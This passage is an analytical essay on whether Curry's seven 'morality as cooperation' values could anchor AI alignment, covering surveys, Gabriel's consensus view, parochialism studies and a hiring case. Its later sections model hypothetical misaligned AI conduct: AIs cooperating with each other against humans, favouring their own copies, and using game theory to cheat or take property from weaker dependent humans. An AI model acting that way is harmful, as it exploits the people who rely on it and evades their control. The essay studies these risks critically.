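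Bloom has utilitarian friends who deny that family ties have any special moral weight, and he notes that some anarchist communities reject deference to superiors. He asks whether such people count against the theory. Curry and colleagues reply that they looked for such views in their survey and found none, which suggests that these people are outliers. They may be at the extremes of normal variation, or they may not face the relevant problem, as when someone has few family commitments. They may also be trying out new morals that will fail because they don't produce stable cooperation, or they may have found a more valuable form of cooperation.

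Calling the dissenting philosophers outliers is partly fair, since the theory makes predictions about societies and a few dissenters don't refute it. But ethnographies mostly describe the norms of a whole society, so a survey of ethnographies was unlikely to find dissenters. The list of possible explanations is also long enough to cover almost any dissenter. And an anarchist commune is a small society, so the theory needs a criterion, set in advance, for how large or long-lasting a group must be before it counts.

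Gintis's account of human origins adds to the difficulty about deference, although he doesn't present it as a criticism. He argues that lethal weapons destroyed the primate hierarchy, because anyone could kill the strongest man in his sleep. Groups then kept their leaders weak and followed those who could persuade them. If he is right, human respect for leaders comes from something closer to coordination than to the contests of strength Curry derives it from.

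It is also unclear which biological findings would count against the theory. Bloom complains that it leaves out the psychological mechanisms behind moral judgement. Alfano and colleagues describe it as a theory of function that doesn't depend on a particular mechanism, just as eating doesn't depend on a particular utensil. Curry and colleagues predict that each moral will be partly heritable and depend on distinct brain structures, but only by also assuming that some of the mechanisms are innate. If geneticists found no such heritability, Curry could give up that assumption and keep the theory.

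Since 2019, the theory's proponents have extended it by combining the seven morals into "moral molecules". Family values and deference together give filial piety, the duty to respect one's parents. Fairness and respect for property give queuing, which divides a scarce resource in order of arrival. For each of the 21 possible pairs, the researchers thought of a candidate and then found an example in existing writing. There are 127 combinations of any size, including the seven single morals (2⁷ − 1). Including violations of the morals raises the number to 2,186 (3⁷ − 1). One of these is mutiny, which combines loyalty among subordinates with disrespect for an officer.

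Combining a short list of moral elements could produce a great variety of moral rules, but it makes the theory harder to refute. For example, family values and respect for property give primogeniture, under which the eldest child inherits everything, while family values and fairness give gavelkind, under which all the sons inherit equally. The theory accommodates both, and its proponents accept that it doesn't predict which combinations societies will adopt. They also say that, with the right elements, the system would contain every possible moral, in which case discovering a new moral rule could never count against the theory.

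Curry and colleagues agree that finding an area of morality unrelated to cooperation would refute the theory. Their prediction about how societies rank the morals is also testable. Researchers could measure the problems a society faces, for example how much it depends on trade or how often it goes to war, and then predict which morals its people will rank highest. This would be a much harder test of the theory than explaining each rule after the fact. If the predictions did no better than chance, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

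### Ideals of life and the stolen sheep

Wong agrees that a core function of morality is to support cooperation, but thinks it may also help people order their conflicting desires through ideals of character and of a worthwhile life. Such ideals often include good relationships, but they can require more than cooperation does. Wong's examples are autonomy, meaning the freedom to pursue one's own idea of a good life, and the Confucian appreciation of ritual, including the grace with which people perform a greeting or a funeral.

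Curry and colleagues accept that a fulfilling life involves more than cooperation, including beauty and the freedom to refuse other people's schemes, but they classify only the cooperative goals as moral. Distinguishing a fulfilling life from a morally good one is useful, but it can't settle whether morality is only cooperation, which is supposed to be an empirical question. If people call a harmless way of life immoral, the theory has to explain that moral judgement too.

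Evidence suggests that many people do make such judgements. Bentahila and colleagues review studies in which people in India and Brazil moralised some actions that Americans considered personal choices or social conventions. Some of these actions concerned loyalty to the group, which MAC includes, but others concerned purity and spiritual degradation. The anthropologist Richard Shweder places these last concerns under an ethics of divinity, which protects the soul. Curry could still argue that such rules serve cooperation without people knowing it, but he would have to show this for each rule.

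Wong also doubts that every serious conflict between values has a single correct resolution. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi says that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both belong to the same tradition, so it is hard to explain their disagreement simply as one society valuing family and another not. Wong suspects that the concept of cooperation is too broad to determine which form of it best suits a given set of conditions. He concludes that pluralism, as an alternative to both extreme relativism and strict universalism, may be the most defensible position. The reply doesn't discuss this case, but in the paper Curry and colleagues also look for a middle way between absolutism and relativism, and cite Wong's earlier work as an example of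 one.

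## Whether the seven morals can anchor AI alignment

A value anchor is a fixed set of values, acceptable across cultures, that developers use to set and judge an AI system's conduct. The case for using the seven morals as one rests on four premises:

- All societies share these values.
- Developers can give shared values to an AI system without imposing one culture on another.
- The values are definite enough to guide what the system does.
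- They suit an agent that isn't human.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse gathered evidence that societies share the seven morals, but did not make this argument. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that AI should follow principles that people with different values can accept, though Gabriel's main example is human rights rather than the seven morals. Hutchins (2024) argues in *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that any intelligent agents who gain from cooperating will work out moral rules for themselves. None of them defends all four premises.

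The evidence supports saying that societies share the seven morals only in the sense that no sampled society condemned any of them. That may be enough for an anchor, since the aim is to avoid values that some culture rejects. The other premises are harder to defend.

### Agreement and legitimacy

Everyone could agree and still be mistaken, so Gabriel concludes that an AI can't become ethical just by learning from what people choose and believe. But Gabriel also doubts that developers should look for the true moral theory. Someone who found it could not convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel suggests looking instead for an "overlapping consensus", the philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement on principles that people endorse for different reasons. For example, some people support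 human rights because they believe life is sacred, and others because they see rights as a contract between citizen and state.

The seven morals look promising by this standard. A Confucian, a Catholic and an atheist can all value reciprocity without agreeing on why. Gabriel also gives a practical reason to align AI with a community's moral beliefs, whether or not they are true: shared values help people solve collective problems and live together. That reason is stronger if morality exists to make cooperation possible.

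The approach Gabriel adapts from Rawls depends on what people would agree to as free and equal parties, which ethnographies don't record. When an ethnographer reports that a society values obedience to its chiefs, the people who obey may never have had a say. The agreement also has to be about how AI should behave, and villagers who admire a brave neighbour haven't agreed that a machine should be brave. Gabriel adds that people must go on endorsing the principles once they have seen them in practice, and nobody can tell whether they would from a description of life before AI.

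The theory's evolutionary explanation creates another difficulty. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that the evolutionary origin of a value gives us reason to doubt it. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Proponents of these arguments say natural selection works like the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

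Universal approval of the seven morals is weaker evidence that they are right if the sixty societies agree because they inherited the same instincts, rather than because each reached the same view independently. So the better the theory explains the agreement, the less the agreement supports the claim that the seven morals are right, although it is still evidence that they help people cooperate.

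Dale and Saad call such arguments extremely controversial and find those that target all moral beliefs the least plausible. Anyone who agrees with Curry that no moral standard exists outside human psychology can also reply that there was no independent truth that evolved beliefs could have failed to match. Dale and Saad answer that even on this view, people might drop a value on reflection once they learned where it came from. Favouritism towards one's own group is an obvious candidate. But they also warn that an AI trained to discount tribal instincts might also discard well-founded beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

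Their practical advice fits badly with a permanently fixed list. They want AI systems to err on the side of changing their values too little in response to these arguments, but they also want human overseers to be able to correct the systems' mistakes. They propose giving power to a "parliament" of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. An anchor would keep a system's values steady, but people would need a way to remove loyalty or deference from the list if it turned out to be a mistake.

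### The manager's nephew

Suppose a hiring manager uses an AI system to screen applicants for one job, and tells it to favour a nephew who is qualified but not the best candidate. Family values support the nephew. So does deference, if the manager is the system's superior, though the manager's employer ranks higher and may forbid nepotism. Reciprocity favours the best candidate, because the manager is paid to hire well. Group loyalty favours the nephew if the group is the family, and the best candidate if it is the firm. Fairness favours the best candidate if people should get what their work merits, but the theory models fairness as compromise over a divisible resource, which is little help when the job can't be split. The seven morals identify most of what is at stake, but the system can't use them to choose a candidate unless they are ranked.

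Curry's rule is that a larger cooperation outweighs a smaller one, but whether this favours the firm or the family depends on what one counts. The firm and all its applicants outnumber the family, which seems to count against the nephew. But hiring him takes the job only from the best candidate, since the other 198 applicants would not have got it anyway. The comparison is then between one disappointed candidate and a slightly worse-off firm on one side and the nephew and his relatives on the other, and it isn't clear which side is larger.

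The case against hiring the nephew is much stronger if the system evaluates nepotism as a general practice. If managers everywhere hired their relatives, good candidates would stop applying and firms would end up with worse workers. But this reasoning judges an act by what would happen if everyone did it and counts strangers equally with relatives, and neither principle is among the seven morals.

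The answer may also depend on the setting. In a town without pensions or unemployment insurance, relatives with jobs may support those without, and hiring the nephew could sustain more cooperation than it damages. Some societies seem to put family before group. A developer who makes the system reject the nephew everywhere chooses one ranking for every society, which anchoring AI to the seven morals was supposed to avoid.

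Gabriel describes a similar difficulty with existing codes of AI ethics. People who agree that AI should be fair may disagree about whether fairness requires only unbiased procedures or also a just distribution of benefits. Gabriel also finds that human rights not to be harmed have wide support but give little guidance about which goals to pursue, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. Adding detail to the seven morals would probably reduce agreement on them too.

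A defender could make the more modest proposal that the system use the seven morals only to rule out options. But it can't reject every option that violates one of them, because in the nephew's case every option does. It could reject acts that violate several and serve none, such as destroying a rival applicant's file out of spite, but hardly anyone needs a theory to identify those.

### Whose group, and which values are missing?

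Some of the seven morals would be dangerous in an AI system even if everyone approves of them in people. Under the 2019 coding scheme, it is good to favour one's own group, go to war for it, take revenge and obey superiors, and respect for property is required only within the group. An AI system used worldwide has no obvious group. It could be loyal to its developer, its developer's country or its current user, and any of these loyalties could set it against everyone else.

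Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, tested whether people condemn wrongs equally wherever they happen. They read seven short stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. In one story a man steals a stranger's money, and in another a man beats his wife without provocation. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale. They then rated it again as if a local authority had called it "not bad", as if it had happened long ago, and as if it had happened far away in another society.

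In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad if they were long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, and the other three showed non-significant trends in that direction. The effects were strong in the Ukrainian village and much smaller among Yasawan villagers in Fiji, with the Californians in between. Even so, people generally did not judge the acts acceptable. Some participants may have been guessing what people in the distant place would think, though Fessler and colleagues consider this unlikely. Everyone also heard the three follow-up questions in the same order.

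Parochialism and reliance on authorities would both be faults in an AI system. Most of the people a widely used system affects live far from its builders, and its operators are authorities who can tell it that a harmful act is fine. Fessler and colleagues warn that reliance on authorities, together with conformity, can support genocide, and that parochialism can leave people elsewhere indifferent to it.

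The list also leaves out values that seem important for AI, including honesty, autonomy and care for outsiders and animals. The table compares Curry's list with two others. Hutchins predicts six rules for any group of cooperating agents. Gabriel cites a survey by Jobin and colleagues of 84 AI ethics documents, which found them converging on five principles.

| MAC moral | Hutchins's predicted rules | Principles in AI ethics codes |
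|---|---|---|
| Family values | None | None |
| Group loyalty | None | None |
| Reciprocity | Enforcement against free riders | None |
| Bravery | None | None |
| Respect for superiors | Respect for authority | None |
| Fairness | None | Justice and fairness |
| Respect for property | Private property | None |
| No separate moral | Liberty, not harming others, honesty | Transparency, avoiding harm, responsibility, privacy |

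Fairness is the only one of the seven morals that also appears in the AI ethics codes. This doesn't prove that the other six are unsuitable, because the codes are biased. Private companies produced the largest share, and regions such as Africa, Central Asia and South America had little part in writing them. Unlike the ethnographies, the codes are about AI, but they are much weaker evidence of worldwide agreement.

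A defender of MAC could derive some of the missing values from the seven morals. Lying undermines exchange, for instance, so honesty may follow from reciprocity. But this gives an AI a reason to be honest only with those whose cooperation it needs. Animals and people not yet born can't return a favour or fight back, though Gabriel mentions that an AI guided by moral principles could take their claims into account.

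Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, uses cooperation to explain why people care for those who can't contribute. On this account, people will risk their lives on a dangerous hunt if they trust their community to look after them when they are old or disabled. The explanation covers members of a community but not foreigners or animals, and it gives an AI system that doesn't age no reason to care for the old. Kuipers, a computer scientist, doesn't think ethics exists only for cooperation, and writes that Curry and his co-authors fall into what the philosopher Allen Buchanan calls the "Cooperation Dogma". Buchanan accepts that moralities began as ways to cooperate, but argues that some have since become more than that.

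### Would an AI develop the same morals?

Hutchins imagines selfish agents with different goals, such as making paperclips, earning profit and preserving biodiversity. All of them do better over time by cooperating than by robbing or fighting one another, so they have a reason to agree on a moral code that limits how each may pursue its goal. An agent tests a rule by asking whether letting everyone act the same way would generally help or hinder the others. Killing fails because it disrupts cooperation. The agents negotiate the details. Researchers could use simulations to find the codes under which agents do best.

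If this argument works, it supports the claim that cooperation produces morality, but not the specific seven morals. Family values and bravery are missing from Hutchins's list, and MAC traces both to features of animal life. For an AI without relatives, *r* in Hamilton's rule is 0, so *rb* can never exceed a positive cost *c*, and the AI has no kin-selection reason to help anyone. Copies of the same model might be the nearest equivalent to kin, but developers would hardly want a system that favoured its copies over people.

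Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. In the simulation in *Why Are We Moral?*, language models played prehistoric hunter-gatherers with different moral dispositions. Across 20 runs in four settings, cooperation and mutual help were the main drivers of survival, and agents with universal or reciprocal morality had the most stable outcomes. But language models learn from human writing, so their behavior is poor evidence of how agents without that background would act. A powerful AI also may not need humans the way hunter-gatherers need one another.

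Hutchins concedes that the scheme could fail in several ways and doesn't claim to have solved alignment. A single AI far ahead of all others would have no group to negotiate with. AI systems might cooperate among themselves and treat people as outsiders. If AI systems could run the economy without human labour, they would lose their main reason to trade with people, and agents that cooperate only out of self-interest will stop when cooperation no longer benefits them.

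In the hawk-dove game, respect for property depends on the two sides being about equally strong. If winning the prize is worth 4 and losing a fight is worth −10, a challenger who wins a share *w* of its fights averages 4*w* − 10(1 − *w*), or 14*w* − 10. Leaving the owner's property alone is worth 0, which is better for an evenly matched challenger, but attacking is better once *w* exceeds 10/14, or about 71%. An AI that would win nine fights in ten averages 2.6 by attacking, so it has no reason within the game to respect anyone's property. Its human opponent averages −8.6 by fighting back and does better to give way. Curry would classify giving way as deference, so the same model that supports property rights between equals also supports human submission to a stronger AI.

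Repeated dealings don't discourage cheating if the weaker side can't retaliate. In Curry's repeated prisoner's dilemma, cheating benefits a player only once, because the other player then stops cooperating. If people depended on an AI so heavily that they had to keep cooperating, it would score 2 in every round by cheating them and only 1 by cooperating.

Developers could still train an AI to respect property and keep its promises when it gains nothing by doing so, since the values in an anchor don't have to be ones the system would have reached by itself. But developers then have to ensure that the AI keeps to those values when they conflict with its other goals, and can't rely on its self-interest for this. Kuipers warns that an algorithm built to maximise its own utility will deliberately exploit partners who trust it if its measure of utility ignores trust, cooperation and the welfare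 of society.

### What language models know about people's values

If the seven morals don't settle the nephew's case, an AI could follow whatever ranking prevails locally, but it would then need to know what people in each place value. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies than about others, and did especially badly on the Middle East.

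Dolan reports that, for the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. The models overestimated moral concern in countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They still underestimated it in non-Western countries when asked in local languages. The pattern was the same for the seven morals, so replacing moral foundations with MAC did not correct these errors.

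The human answers came from online surveys, whose participants may be better educated and more connected than their neighbours. The models are also several generations old. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that advanced models trained to follow instructions matched people's moral attitudes much better than earlier or smaller ones, but still matched Western nations best. It measured correlation, which can miss the kind of error that Zewail and colleagues found, because a model that rated every non-Western country half a point too low could still rank those countries correctly. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap, but neither study measures how much remains in the models of late 2026.

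Local values would not be a safe guide even if they were perfectly known. Gabriel points out that a society can widely support oppressive practices, and that a global technology may be hard to divide into national versions.

A model can also predict a society's values correctly without acting on them. It might predict that people in some country put family first and still give the advice a Californian manager would give. Models show signs of having moral leanings of their own. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) cites work by Aksoy in which models' answers to a moral foundations questionnaire varied across eight languages, with some models imposing norms typical of English speakers. But a questionnaire doesn't test how a model makes decisions. A better test would give a model the 200 applications and the manager's instruction, vary the country, and record whom it shortlists and whether it tells the manager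 the truth about how it chose.
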